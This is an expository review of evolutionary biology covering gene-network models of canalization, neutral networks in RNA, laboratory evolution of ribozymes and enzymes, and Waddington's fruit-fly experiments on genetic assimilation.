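Siegal and Bergman (2002), in *Waddington's canalization revisited*, extended Wright's kind of explanation from enzymes to networks of genes that switch one another on and off. Andreas Wagner had found in 1996 that such networks become more robust under stabilizing selection. Siegal and Bergman adapted his model to ask whether that selection was necessary.

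Each individual in the model has ten genes and a table of numbers, W. The entry w_ij is the effect of gene j's product on gene i. A positive number means activation, a negative one repression and zero no effect. Development begins from a fixed pattern in which each gene is either on (+1) or off (−1). At each step, every gene adds up its inputs and takes a new level:

s_i(t+1) = f(Σ_j w_ij s_j(t)), with f(x) = 2/(1 + e^(−ax)) − 1.

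Siegal and Bergman usually set a to 100, which makes f almost a switch, so a positive sum turns the gene fully on and a negative sum turns it off. The pattern that the network settles into is the phenotype, and an individual whose pattern does not settle within 100 steps dies.

Each population started as 500 copies of one founder whose pattern settled. Each offspring inherited each row of its table from a randomly chosen parent, and mutation replaced an entry with a new random number in about one offspring in ten. In the first runs, fitness also fell with distance from the founder's pattern. Siegal and Bergman then weakened and finally removed this stabilizing selection. They measured robustness by replacing one entry at random and recording how far the settled pattern moved.

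Sensitivity to mutation fell quickly under strong stabilizing selection. It fell about as quickly without it, even though the pattern drifted far from the founder's and the only remaining requirement was that development settle. Parents whose offspring often failed to settle left fewer descendants, but this did not fully explain the result, because sensitivity still fell when Siegal and Bergman let each pair keep producing offspring until one settled.

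The switch shows how a network can become more robust without changing its phenotype. Suppose that three active genes affect a fourth with weights of 1.2, 0.9 and −0.3. The sum is 1.8, so the gene is on. If a mutation changes 0.9 to −0.6, the sum falls to 0.3 and the gene stays on. With weights of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3, the gene is also on, but the sum is only 0.3. Changing 0.2 to −0.6 lowers it to −0.5 and turns the gene off.

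Densely connected networks gained the most robustness. Random networks in which 75 percent of the possible connections between genes were present did not start out especially robust. But after 400 generations they were less sensitive to mutation than networks with 40 percent, which were less sensitive than networks with 14 percent. In the densest group, the proportion of mutations that left development stable rose from 73 to 95 percent.

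These results show that robustness can evolve without selection for a particular phenotype, at least in this model. They are less informative about how fast robustness evolves in nature. At a mutation rate of 10⁻⁵ per gene, about one individual in 10,000 would have a new mutation in a ten-gene network, a thousand times fewer than in the simulations. The model also treats any individual whose network keeps oscillating as dead, although some real gene networks work by oscillating. Siegal and Bergman acknowledge that it is hard to imagine a natural population in which development must be stable but its outcome doesn't matter, but they argue that the requirement for stability would still operate alongside ordinary stabilizing selection.

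A model of a real network gave a similar result. When George von Dassow and colleagues simulated the genes that divide a fly embryo into segments, the first version that produced the right pattern was also highly robust, without any selection for robustness. But de Visser and colleagues mention later, unpublished simulations in which simpler, less robust versions could have come first. If so, selection may have contributed to the modern network's robustness.

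### How much comes from biochemistry

*Boolean* models simplify further by treating each gene as either on or off. A rule for switching a gene is *canalizing* if at least one input has a value that fixes the outcome regardless of the other inputs. In the rule "on if A is on, or if B and C are both on", A is a canalizing input because the gene is on whenever A is on. If A is off, the gene is off whenever B or C is off. A rule is *nested canalizing*, as this one is, if its inputs can be ordered so that each has a value that fixes the outcome when the earlier inputs have not.

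Kadelka (2026), in *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks*, reports that such rules make up nearly all of the rules in 122 expert-built models of particular gene networks. They would rarely arise by chance. Of the 65,536 possible rules for a gene with four inputs, only 3,512, about 5 percent, are canalizing, and the share shrinks rapidly as inputs are added. The rules also affect stability. In networks with random rules, a change in one gene tends to spread further as the number of connections increases, but in networks made entirely of nested canalizing rules, it changes one gene on average at the next step, however many inputs each gene has.

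Kadelka lists three possible reasons why these rules are so common: selection for robustness, selection for the capacity to adapt, and biochemistry. Proteins that regulate genes often bind cooperatively, change one another's shape or act only above a sharp threshold, and these mechanisms naturally produce canalizing logic. For example, a repressor that physically blocks the start of a gene keeps that gene off whatever the activators do. A rule such as "on if exactly one of A and B is on" needs a more elaborate arrangement. The biochemical explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet worked out how much of the pattern it accounts for.

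The pattern may also be exaggerated. Some modellers assume nested canalizing rules when they reconstruct a network from limited data, so the rules they report partly reflect that assumption. Canalizing rules also differ from canalization in Waddington's sense, which concerns whole organisms, and very few studies have yet compared the two in living systems. Kadelka describes one difference between them. Canalizing rules make development more likely to reach its usual end state after a disturbance, but they leave the end states easier to disturb than the routes to them.

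### More variance without lost buffering

If robustness belongs to the whole network, breaking almost any part of it might expose hidden variation. Bergman and Siegal tested this in 2003 by disabling genes in simulated networks. Disabling most of the genes, and perhaps all, revealed variation, and data on gene activity in yeast strains that each lacked one gene suggested the same. Simulated populations also adapted faster to a new optimum when gene-disabling mutations could occur. On this evidence, a gene that reveals variation when it fails need not be a specialised capacitor.

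The amount of hidden variation may depend more on network size than on the strength of selection. In *Genetic and environmental factors affecting cryptic variations in gene regulatory networks*, Iwasaki, Tsuda and Kawata (2013) simulated populations of 100,000 evolving in familiar environments, then exposed them to a new one. Stronger stabilizing selection reduced the visible variation but did not eliminate the hidden variation, which depended largely on the number of genes in the network. Populations that had regularly experienced more environments held less hidden variation, as expected if selection had already acted on more of their alleles.

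Breaking a gene can expose hidden variation even if the gene buffered nothing, as the earlier example of gene G showed. *The Population Genetic Theory of Hidden Variation and Genetic Robustness* (Hermisson and Wagner, 2004) generalizes this result. If the effects of alleles depend on other genes or on the environment, a population at equilibrium under stabilizing selection will generally show more genetic variance after a genetic or environmental change, whether or not the original state was canalized.

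A model with 100 loci shows why. In the old environment, one copy of the mutant allele shifts the trait by 1 at fifty loci and by 0.1 at the other fifty. In each group, half the mutant alleles raise the trait and half lower it, so the mean stays at the best value. In the new environment, the two groups swap effects. Let u be 10⁻⁵ and k be 0.1. A shift of 1 then reduces fitness by 0.1 and a shift of 0.1 reduces it by 0.001, so the mutant alleles have equilibrium frequencies of 0.0001 and 0.01 in the old environment.

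| Group of fifty loci | Shift in old environment | Shift in new environment | Allele frequency | V_A in old environment | V_A in new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, then weak | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Weak, then strong | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | about 1 |
| All 100 loci | | | | 0.02 | about 1 |

V_A rises about fiftyfold as soon as the environment changes, because alleles had become common at loci that had weak effects in the old environment and have strong effects in the new one. Selection had kept alleles rare at the loci that had strong effects before. The trait is exactly as sensitive to *new* mutations as it was, since fifty loci still have strong effects and fifty have weak ones. A population that had evolved in the new environment would show the same fiftyfold rise on entering the old one, so the rise does not show that the trait was better buffered in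 the environment where the population evolved.

The result depends on effects changing by different amounts at different loci. If every effect simply doubled, V_A would rise fourfold and new mutations would also become more disruptive, a real loss of robustness. The geneticist James Rendel assumed something close to this in an older method for analysing experiments that expose hidden variation. He supposed that all the genes feed into one hidden quantity, which a single curve converts into the trait. A rise in variance then means the population has moved to a steeper part of the curve. With two or more hidden quantities, the trait can become more sensitive to one and less sensitive to another, and variance can rise even if overall sensitivity falls.

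Researchers can separate the two explanations by measuring the effects of new mutations before and after the change, which takes far more work than measuring existing variance. Hermisson and Wagner reviewed the experiments then available and found no convincing proof that selection had favoured resistance to mutations. They cite a study of halteres, the small balancing organs of flies, which used lines from different populations that selection had not held to a single shared optimum. Variation among the lines did not increase when they carried a major mutation. This result fits the argument, but it comes from a single study of one organ.

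### Frank's paradox of robustness

Protecting a system's parts changes how selection acts on them, even if the protection arose for some other reason. In *Robustness and complexity*, Frank (2023) calls the result the paradox of robustness: the better a system guards against the failure of its components, the more those components tend to decay.

His main biological example is cancer. Some genes act as brakes on cell division, and others make damaged cells kill themselves. If a species evolves another such protection, losing an existing brake does less harm, because the new mechanism stops some of the cells that escape. Selection on the brake weakens, so mutations that impair it become more common. If the species later lost the added protection, it would be worse off than before that protection evolved.

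In a population where mutation and selection balance at 1,000 loci, each with a mutation rate of 10⁻⁵ and harmful alleles that reduce fitness by 0.01 per copy, individuals carry two such alleles on average and lose about 2 percent of their fitness. A new protection that removes nine-tenths of the harm cuts the loss to 0.2 percent at first. But the alleles then become ten times as common, until individuals carry twenty on average and the loss is back at 2 percent. The population now depends on the protection, because removing it would reduce fitness by about 18 percent.

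A gene that began as a minor safeguard can therefore look like a powerful capacitor when an experimenter disables it. Frank connects this with *constructive neutral evolution*, an older theory of how cells become more complex without any benefit. In some organisms, an editing process changes the letter C to U in RNA copies of genes. At the edited sites it no longer matters whether the DNA specifies C or U, so mutations between the two accumulate by chance. Losing the editing would then damage many proteins at once.

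Frank thinks the logic of the paradox must be right but leaves open how much of evolution it explains, and he admits that compelling biological examples are hard to find. Biologists would have to show when a new protection arose and then trace the decay of the older components. His best example comes from computer storage. Manufacturers once made individual hard drives highly reliable, at great expense, because a failed drive meant lost data. Engineers later spread partly duplicated data across arrays of drives, so the system could rebuild the contents of any drive that failed. Once single failures mattered less, designers deliberately chose cheaper drives that failed more often. They can still replace the whole design, but a species cannot start again, because its weakened components now depend on the protection.

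## Neutral networks in models and test-tube evolution

Mutations that have no immediate effect can still accumulate, and they may alter what the next mutation does. Robustness therefore may not slow adaptation, even though it leaves selection little to work on at first. Biologists worked out much of this idea using RNA, because a computer can predict the shape of a short RNA molecule from its sequence.

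### Many sequences, one shape

An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of unit, written A, C, G and U. The chain folds back on itself because G pairs with C, A with U and, more weakly, G with U. The pattern of pairs is the molecule's shape, which serves as the phenotype. There are about 16.8 million possible sequences of 12 units. In *Genetic correlations greatly increase mutational robustness*, Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues (2015) predicted by computer that 85 percent of them do not fold and the rest form just 57 shapes. For 20 units there are about 1.1 trillion sequences and 11,218 shapes. According to *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts*, 95 percent of the 20-unit sequences belong to only 10 percent of the shapes.

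Two sequences are neighbours if a single mutation converts one into the other. A sequence of 12 units has 36 neighbours, since each unit can change into any of three others. A *neutral network* is a set of genotypes that have the same phenotype and are connected by single mutations. A population can drift across such a network without any change in phenotype.

Peter Schuster and colleagues coined the term "neutral network" in their work on RNA, but John Maynard Smith had described the idea for proteins in 1970. He argued that evolution could proceed smoothly only if single mutations connected functional proteins to one another. He also thought that a sequence one mutation away from a working protein was more likely to work than a sequence chosen at random.

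Greenbury and colleagues tested this second claim by comparing the predicted RNA shapes with a map that assigned the same shapes to sequences at random. *The Ascent of the Abundant* reports that 218,576 sequences, or 1.3 percent of the total, have the second most common 12-unit shape. If those sequences were scattered at random, each would have an average of 0.47 neighbours with the same shape (36 × 0.013), and most paths of neutral mutations would end after a step or two. Large networks need an average of about one or more. In the predicted map, sequences with the same shape are clustered closely enough for large networks to form.

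### A network of three genotypes

A genotype with three sites, each either 0 or 1, has eight possible forms, and each form has three neighbours. Suppose that 000, 001 and 011 produce phenotype A, 100 and 010 produce B, 101 produces C, 111 produces D and 110 produces E.

| Genotype | Neighbours that also produce A | Other phenotypes one mutation away |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 001 | B |
| 001 | 000 and 011 | C |
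| 011 | 001 | B and D |

Changing the first site from 0 to 1 produces B in the first genotype, C in the second and D in the third. The three genotypes look the same before this mutation, but its effect depends on the other two sites. The differences at those sites are therefore cryptic variation, which the new mutation exposes.

If the environment changes so that D becomes the best phenotype, a population consisting entirely of 000 cannot produce D with one mutation. It first has to drift through 001 to 011. A population already spread over the whole network includes individuals that need only one mutation to produce D.

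Genotype 001 is the most robust of the three, because two of its three possible mutations leave the phenotype unchanged. It can therefore reach only one new phenotype by a single mutation. But without it, a population at 000 could not drift to 011, which is one mutation away from D.

### Robust genotypes and robust phenotypes

In 2008 Andreas Wagner found both effects in RNA. As *A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* summarises his result, a more robust *sequence* has fewer new shapes among its neighbours, but a more robust *shape* has more new shapes around its whole network. A likely reason is that robust shapes have more sequences, which spread further through the space of possible sequences and border on more other shapes.

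Wagner's result describes the whole network, but a real population occupies only part of it. *Revisiting Robustness and Evolvability* followed simulated populations of 100 RNA molecules drifting from a single sequence, with one neutral mutation per molecule per generation. Populations with a common, robust shape could reach more new shapes than populations with a rare one. But that mutation rate is extremely high, and access to many shapes doesn't guarantee access to the one that a new environment favours. *The Ascent of the Abundant*, by contrast, tested whether common RNA shapes are easy to reach but poor starting points for further evolution, and later work cites it as evidence that robustness can slow adaptation.

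Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner extended the idea to gene regulation in 2007. They used simulated gene networks broadly similar to Siegal and Bergman's, in which the genotype is a set of connections between genes. Whitacre (2009) recounts in *Degeneracy* that neutral changes could lead to sets of connections almost as different from one another as two random ones. Different parts of the neutral network also bordered on different phenotypes.

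Whitacre argues that whether robustness helps a system evolve depends on its source. Several groups had added neutral mutations to simulated evolution and found little effect on how well the populations adapted. In Whitacre's simulations, systems with redundant proteins tolerated mutations but had access to few new phenotypes. Systems whose proteins overlapped only partly in function, an arrangement he calls degeneracy, were both robust and evolvable. An identical spare copy protects against damage, but switching from one copy to the other doesn't change what further mutations can do.

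### When robustness speeds adaptation

Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010), in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, used a general population model to work out when robustness helps adaptation. A fraction q of mutations is neutral, so q measures robustness. Each non-neutral mutation changes the phenotype to one of the K alternatives that the genotype can reach, out of P in total. Each neutral mutation gives its carrier a new random set of K. All the alternatives are lethal at first. The environment then changes so that one of them becomes the best phenotype, and they calculated the average time until it appears.

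An individual is *adaptable* if one mutation can give it the best phenotype. In a population with no adaptable individuals, a neutral mutation must first create an adaptable genotype, and a fraction qK/P of all mutations do this. A second mutation must then produce the best phenotype, as a fraction (1 − q)/K of mutations in adaptable individuals do. The table uses K = 5 and P = 100.

| Robustness, q | Mutations that create an adaptable genotype | Mutations in adaptable individuals that produce the best phenotype |
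|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 2% |

Robustness makes the first step more likely and the second less likely, so adaptation is fastest at an intermediate level of robustness. Draghi and colleagues confirmed this in simulated populations of 10,000 individuals. But if every genotype can reach every phenotype, so that K equals P, all individuals are adaptable from the start and robustness only slows adaptation. The best level of robustness for fast adaptation rises as K falls relative to P.

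For RNA molecules 40 nucleotides long, Draghi and colleagues estimated that K is about 19 and P is more than 60,000. A neutral mutation replaced about 30 percent of the phenotypes within reach, whereas in the basic model it replaces all of them. Simulated RNA populations still adapted fastest at intermediate robustness. An experiment that compares one robust strain with one fragile strain could therefore find that either adapts faster, depending on how robust each one is.

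In larger populations, robustness is less likely to speed adaptation, presumably because some individuals are adaptable even when robustness is low. But robustness is more likely to increase the number of different phenotypes that mutation produces in each generation.

Small populations hold few genotypes at once. If a gene has 1,000 copies in a population and a neutral mutation rate of 10⁻⁵, a new neutral variant arises about once in a hundred generations, and drift soon removes most such variants. The population therefore moves across the network almost as a single point. It moves as fast as a large population because neutral mutations become fixed at the neutral mutation rate whatever the population size, which here means one step every 100,000 generations.

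### Gaps and repetition

Neutral networks are often broken into pieces. In a paired region of RNA, single mutations can turn a G–C pair into G–U and then into A–U, but they cannot turn G–C into C–G without breaking the pair. Greenbury and colleagues note that this divides the sequences for a shape with n pairs into about 2ⁿ separate networks, or about 32 for five pairs. A population in one network can reach another only through a double mutation or through a different shape.

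Fragmentation may be worse for complex phenotypes. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*, which studied computer programs that copy themselves, found more of it among programs with more complex abilities. Fragmentation decreased when programs could acquire extra abilities along the way, which raised the proportion of genotype pairs with a path between them by 63 percent for the most complex phenotype.

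Neighbouring genotypes also tend to have similar phenotypes within reach of a mutation. Greenbury and colleagues found that this slows the discovery of new phenotypes, since a neutral mutation often leaves much the same ones within reach. But the clustering also has an advantage, because the neighbours of a molecule that folds are more likely to fold than random sequences are.

Most studies of predicted RNA shapes simplify by giving each sequence only its most stable shape, although a real molecule can switch between several. García-Galindo, Ahnert and Martin (2023), in *The non-deterministic genotype–phenotype map of RNA secondary structure*, instead gave each sequence a set of probabilities for the shapes it can take.

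Laboratory work has shown that networks for quite different functions can meet in real molecules. Schultes and Bartel designed an RNA sequence 42 mutations from a molecule that joins RNA strands and 44 from one that cuts them. *Many Activities, One Structure* recounts that the sequence could both join and cut, though very weakly, and that a few mutations toward either molecule made it much better at that molecule's function. *Genotype network intersections promote evolutionary innovation* later found versions of the two molecules that were only 14 mutations apart, each about as active as its original, and tested the combinations of mutations between them.

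### Ribozymes given a new substrate

Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner (2011), in *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme*, tested whether accumulated hidden variation speeds adaptation. They used a ribozyme, an RNA enzyme, that cuts other RNA and works even at 80 °C. For ten generations, they added about one mutation per molecule per generation and kept the molecules that could still cut the usual RNA. They ran two lines, A and B, under the same conditions, except that B also contained a chemical that destabilises folding. By the end, fewer than 1 percent of sampled molecules were free of mutations, but neither line's overall activity had changed significantly.

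Hayden and colleagues then replaced an oxygen atom at the cutting site of the target RNA with sulphur, which made the RNA harder to cut. They started one new line from A, one from B and a control from the original population, with about ten trillion molecules in each. All three lines evolved under the same conditions, with a mutation rate of now only about 0.16 per molecule per generation.

All three lines improved over eight generations. By generation 5, the amount of ribozyme that reacted had increased by an average of 19.5 percent per generation in the line from A, 15.5 percent in the line from B and 2.5 percent in the control. The two lines with hidden variation had adapted about eight and six times as fast as the control. These ratios come from the generation with the widest gap, so they overstate the difference across the whole experiment.

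Most of the improvement in line B came from molecules with some or all of four mutations, which together raised the reaction rate on the new target from 0.20 to 0.46 per minute. Hayden and colleagues did not detect the full combination in either line before they changed the target, but many molecules in line B already had two or three of the mutations. No sampled molecule in the control line had three of them at the start, and only three molecules, or 0.2 percent, had all four by generation 8. The hidden variation had brought line B close to a good solution, much as drift to 011 brings a population close to D.

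The mutations were not perfectly hidden, because one of the four, tested alone, reduced activity on the usual target by about a third. The effects of the other three were not statistically significant. The line from A is also harder to interpret, because its most successful variant, which made up 31 percent of the population by generation 8, could cut the new target only when mixed with other, active ribozymes.

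The experiment's only control line began with almost no variation. The experiment therefore compares a large amount of hidden variation with practically none, whereas most natural populations have some.

### Enzymes with stability to spare

Robustness can help even before hidden variation builds up. In *Protein stability promotes evolvability*, Bloom, Labthavikul and colleagues (2006) compared two versions of a cytochrome P450, an enzyme that adds oxygen to fatty acids. The versions differed at 8 of 464 amino acids and were about equally active, but the second was more stable. Ten minutes of heating permanently unfolded half of the first version at 47 °C and half of the second at 62 °C.

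Bloom and colleagues added an average of 4.5 mutations per gene to each version. In samples of 522 mutants, 33 percent from the less stable version still folded, compared with 61 percent from the more stable one. They then tested mutants of each version on new substrates, with 8,160 mutant-substrate combinations per version. The less stable version produced 4 mutants with new or improved activity, and the more stable one produced 13. If both were equally likely to produce such mutants, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty.

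The chemistry of individual mutations is stronger evidence than these small numbers. Neither version originally acted on the drug naproxen. One mutation gave the stable version this ability but lowered its unfolding temperature by 8 °C. The same mutation made the less stable version misfold, which left it inactive. Here robustness increased the number of phenotypes that a single genotype could reach, whereas in Draghi's basic model that number, K, does not depend on robustness.

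Bloom and colleagues could not tell whether mutations that create new functions are especially destabilising. Tokuriki, Stricher and colleagues (2008), in *How Protein Stability and New Functions Trade Off*, later estimated how 548 mutations from laboratory evolution of 22 enzymes affected stability. The mutations that altered function reduced stability by an average of 0.9 kilocalories per mole, slightly less than the 1.3 for all possible mutations in those enzymes. Extra stability therefore seems to help mainly by making proteins more tolerant of mutations in general.

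Some proteins show the opposite pattern. *Viral protein instability enhances host-range evolvability* (2022) measured how readily a virus that infects bacteria evolved to use a second receptor on its host. All six populations with the least stable engineered version of the viral protein succeeded within a day. Most heat-stable versions took longer or succeeded less often. One never succeeded, though another did almost as well as the unstable version. An unstable protein may sometimes take on a shape that fits the new receptor. If so, stability would remove a useful source of variation.

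Evolution can produce mutational robustness even when selection acts only on a protein's usual function. Bloom, Lu and colleagues showed this by letting P450 enzymes evolve neutrally in the laboratory (*Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, 2007). Three years earlier, Hermisson and Wagner had found no convincing experimental proof of such selection. The result applies to single proteins in large populations, where it is most likely in theory.

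A 2026 study of P450 enzymes suggests that stability may have had a similar role in nature. *Thermostable ancestors enabled evolutionary diversification of promiscuous chemical defence enzymes* reconstructed ancient members of the family from modern sequences. The earliest were very heat-stable and acted weakly on a wide range of foreign chemicals. Their descendants diversified. However, Li, Majic and Westmann (2026) warn in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* that such reconstructions can make ancient proteins look more stable than they were.

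### From yellow fluorescence to green

In *Cryptic genetic variation accelerates evolution by opening access to diverse adaptive peaks*, Zheng, Payne and Wagner (2019) ran the test in living bacteria. They let variation accumulate in the gene for a yellow fluorescent protein in *Escherichia coli*, then selected for green fluorescence. Populations with the accumulated variation adapted faster and reached higher fitness than control populations that began this second stage without it. They also evolved more varied solutions, while the controls tended to evolve similar ones.

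The order in which mutations arise helps explain the difference. Suppose mutation X makes the protein greener only if mutation Y is already present, and Y alone is useless or slightly harmful. A population selected for green from the start will rarely keep Y long enough for X to appear, but one with accumulated variation may already contain Y. Zheng and colleagues found that some of the accumulated mutations had been harmful, so the stored variation was not entirely cryptic.

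Hidden differences can also make adaptation harder to predict. In *Cryptic genetic variation shapes the adaptive evolutionary potential* (2019), researchers evolved related enzymes from different species towards the same new function. The enzyme that was best at the start ended with a less optimal result.

Zheng and colleagues (*Selection enhances protein evolvability by increasing mutational robustness and foldability*, 2020) put yellow fluorescent proteins under strong, weak or no selection for yellow over four generations, then selected all of them for green over four more. The populations strongly selected for yellow became the greenest and accumulated the most mutations, probably because their proteins folded better. This is consistent with Masel's argument that selection can improve a store of variation by removing destructive alleles. But selection also favoured mutations that improved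 folding, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from removing destructive alleles.

Greater tolerance of mutations does not always help a population evolve a new trait faster. Li and colleagues describe an experiment with *E. coli* that carried either one or two copies of a fluorescent protein gene. Bacteria with two copies accumulated more mutations and genetic diversity, but did not consistently evolve a new colour faster. Often one copy stopped working before it acquired a new function. This fits Whitacre's claim that simple redundancy adds robustness without necessarily adding useful variation.

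Bacteria can also evolve greater evolvability by becoming *less* robust at a particular place in the genome. In another experiment, published in 2025 and reviewed by Li and colleagues, researchers forced populations of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly between two states. One lineage evolved a short repeated DNA sequence that mutated very easily and worked as a genetic switch.

### From single molecules to whole organisms

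These experiments show that variation with little effect on one function can help a molecule acquire another. But their conditions make it much easier to explore neutral networks than conditions in most animals and plants do. Each ribozyme received ten mutations in ten generations. A gene that mutates at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per generation would take a million generations to receive as many. In a sexual population with an N_e of 10,000, drift keeps copies of that gene closely related, so any two differ by only about 0.4 neutral mutations on average. Such a population occupies a tiny part of any one gene's network, and most of its hidden variation consists of different combinations of alleles at many genes.

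Recombination keeps changing those combinations. A ribozyme passes on all four of its useful mutations together, but four alleles at unlinked loci separate when a sexual organism reproduces. If each allele has a frequency of 10 percent, only about one egg or sperm in 10,000 will carry all four. But recombination can also bring together alleles that arose in different individuals, so its overall effect could be positive or negative.

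A molecule in a test tube also has only one task, while a gene in an animal often affects many tissues. Jiang, Kreitman and Reinitz (2023), in *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms*, modeled this in organisms with 10,000 regulatory genes controlling many cell types. They defined robustness as the chance that a mutation leaves a given cell type unchanged. Populations adapted best when robustness was about 0.99, compared with about 0.5 in a classical neutral-network model. In an organism with 1,000 cell types, a mutation would change 500 of them on average at a robustness of 0.5, but only ten at 0.99. A mutation that changes hundreds of cell types is very unlikely to be beneficial overall.

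In this model, Jiang and colleagues let populations evolve in a constant environment for eight million generations, then changed which phenotype was best. The more robust populations had accumulated more genetic diversity, but they adapted no faster than equally robust populations that began with a single genotype. However, the model's regulatory genes did not recombine. The new environment also changed only which cell types were favoured, not how genes affected them, so it could not expose variation through gene-by-environment interaction.

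## Stress and crossing experiments that expose hidden variation in animals and plants

In whole animals and plants, experimenters usually look for hidden variation that their stocks already contain. They expose it by disturbing development with a brief shock, or by changing the genetic background with a mutation or a cross. The best-known shock experiments are Waddington's work on fruit flies in the 1950s.

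### Waddington's heat shocks

Two short crossveins link the long veins of a fruit fly's wing. Waddington used a wild strain from Edinburgh in which the crossveins were always complete under normal conditions. When he kept young pupae at 40 °C for four hours, 34 percent of the adults had a gap in the rear crossvein or lacked it. An abnormality like this, caused by the environment but resembling the effect of a mutation, is called a *phenocopy*.

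He bred two lines from this stock. In every generation he heated pupae, then bred the upward line only from crossveinless flies and the downward line only from flies with normal wings. He usually examined more than a thousand flies per line. From the fifth generation on, he heated only pupae aged 21 to 23 hours, the most sensitive age. The table gives the share of heated flies that were crossveinless.

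| Generation | Upward line | Downward line |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 34% |
| 10 | 71% | 24% |
| 14 | 79% | 8% |
| 16 | 85% | 7% |
| 20 | 98% | 23% |
| 23 | 97% | 14% |

Waddington could not explain why the trait partly returned in the downward line after generation 16.

He also let some pupae of the upward line develop without heat shock. All of these flies had complete crossveins until generation 14, when a few did not, and 1 to 2 percent were crossveinless by generation 16. He bred from these crossveinless flies to produce four lines in which 67 to 95 percent of flies were crossveinless at 25 °C without heat shock. At 18 °C the share was 99 or 100 percent, even though heat had originally produced the trait.

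### Assimilation without the inheritance of acquired characters

Ordinary selection could have made the response to heat hereditary if the trait depends on a threshold, although the result looks like the inheritance of an acquired character. In the model shown in the diagram *Evolution of genetic assimilation*, a fly becomes crossveinless when the concentration of some activating factor exceeds a threshold. Heat lowers the threshold, so flies that were close to it become crossveinless. Selection then raises the average concentration until some flies exceed even the normal threshold.

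In an invented example, twenty independent loci affect a fly's crossvein. At each locus, one of two alleles slightly weakens the vein, so a fly has between 0 and 40 weakening alleles. Without a heat shock, a fly needs at least 20 of them to be crossveinless, but after a heat shock 10 are enough.

| Frequency of weakening alleles | Average number per fly | Crossveinless after heat | Crossveinless without heat |
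|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 27% | 0.002% |
| 0.3 | 12 | 80% | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | 16 | 98% | 13% |

At the start only about one unheated fly in 46,000 is crossveinless, so a breeder working without heat would have almost nothing to select. Heat reveals which flies have more weakening alleles than average, and breeding from them makes those alleles more common. Once their frequency reaches 0.3, a few unheated flies are crossveinless, much as in Waddington's generation 14. These flies appear because selection and recombination have produced combinations of alleles that were too rare to find in the original stock, not because the heat changed any allele.

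Waddington also thought that existing alleles were responsible. His crosses suggested that many genes on several chromosomes were involved, and selection had worked from the start. New mutations could have become common in so few generations only if each had arisen in many flies at once. He added that crossveinless wings have no apparent value in the heat. He had picked the trait arbitrarily from several phenocopies, so the result did not support the idea that the environment directs heredity towards useful changes.

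Waddington believed that selection had also canalized the new phenotype, a step the threshold model does not require. Marzec, Pelletier and colleagues (2022) tested his idea in a preprint, *Reexamining Waddington*, using six replicate fly lines selected for missing crossveins. If Waddington was right, lines partway through the change should have been easier to disturb than lines in which either the old or the new phenotype was firmly established. Marzec and colleagues exposed flies to a mutagen and reared them at different temperatures, but found no such difference. Selection lasted fewer than 25 generations, so canalization might still evolve more slowly.

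Even without heat stress, uncrowded flies from the upward lines survived less well than uncrowded flies from the downward lines. Alleles with no visible effect on the wing may therefore have had other effects that selection could act on.

### Ether and the bithorax phenotype

Flies have one pair of wings and, behind them, a pair of halteres. When young embryos are exposed to ether vapour, some grow into adults whose halteres have partly turned into wings, as in flies with *bithorax* mutations. In an experiment published in 1956, Waddington exposed embryos to ether in each generation and bred from the affected adults. *Inheritance of Acquired Traits in Insects and Other Animals* (2021) reports that in fewer than 30 generations, some flies developed the phenotype without ether treatment.

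The genetics was less clear than for the crossveins. Waddington later found that the assimilated stock had an inherited condition that acted through the mother, so some offspring of affected mothers developed the phenotype without ether. He could not tell whether this condition had been very rare in the original population or had arisen by mutation during the experiment.

Existing alleles can at least make flies more sensitive to ether. In 1996 Greg Gibson and David Hogness repeated the ether treatment and raised the share of affected flies from 13 to 45 percent in eight generations. The frequency of a variant of *Ultrabithorax*, the gene that makes halteres differ from wings, rose from 39 to 87 percent, while the frequencies of variants of three unrelated genes hardly changed. Paaby and Gibson cite this work to argue that standard quantitative genetics can explain a phenomenon that many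 people had found very surprising.

### Testing new mutations and epigenetic changes

Besides revealing existing alleles, heat can activate *transposable elements*, stretches of DNA that insert themselves elsewhere in the genome. It might also cause *epigenetic* changes, which alter gene activity but not the DNA sequence and are sometimes inherited. In *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025) examined both possibilities in flies selected for *ectopic veins*, extra wing veins that heat shocks also induce.

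The experiment used four inbred lines descended from wild flies and a mixed population made by crossing the four. From the eighth generation, some flies in the mixed population developed extra veins without heat, and after further selection every fly had them. One inbred line, D907, also assimilated the trait, but another, D208, never did. The other two died out after three generations of heat shocks.

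Sabarís and colleagues looked for new insertions by sequencing pooled DNA from 100 females of each population. The assimilated lines had about as many new insertions as the others. None in those lines exceeded a frequency of 50 percent, and only eight exceeded 10 percent. Those eight lay outside coding regions and had no link to genes whose activity had changed. If new insertions had driven the response, selection should have made at least some of them common.

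The most important allele Sabarís and colleagues found was an old insertion in the gene *Cad96Ca*. It was fairly common in the original D907 flies and rare in the mixed population, and it became more common in every line that evolved extra veins. The gene's activity fell in those lines, and flies grew extra veins in similar places when the researchers lowered its activity directly. D907 had kept both versions of the gene despite inbreeding, probably because part of one chromosome was inverted in some flies. Inverted and normal chromosomes rarely recombine, which helps preserve the differences between them.

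The evidence against epigenetic inheritance is less direct. D907 began with 3.9 times as much genetic variation as D208. If heat alone could cause the necessary heritable changes, D208 should have responded too. But D208 might have failed to respond for other reasons, and the selection experiment in D907 had no replicate.

Sabarís and colleagues also selected for extra veins in flies that were never heat-shocked, and the trait became common in those lines too. In D907, selection with and without heat reduced the activity of the same two genes, *Cad96Ca* and *Hsp83* (the fly gene for Hsp90). The trait could therefore spread in D907 without heat-induced changes, although an epigenetic contribution remains possible in the more variable mixed population.

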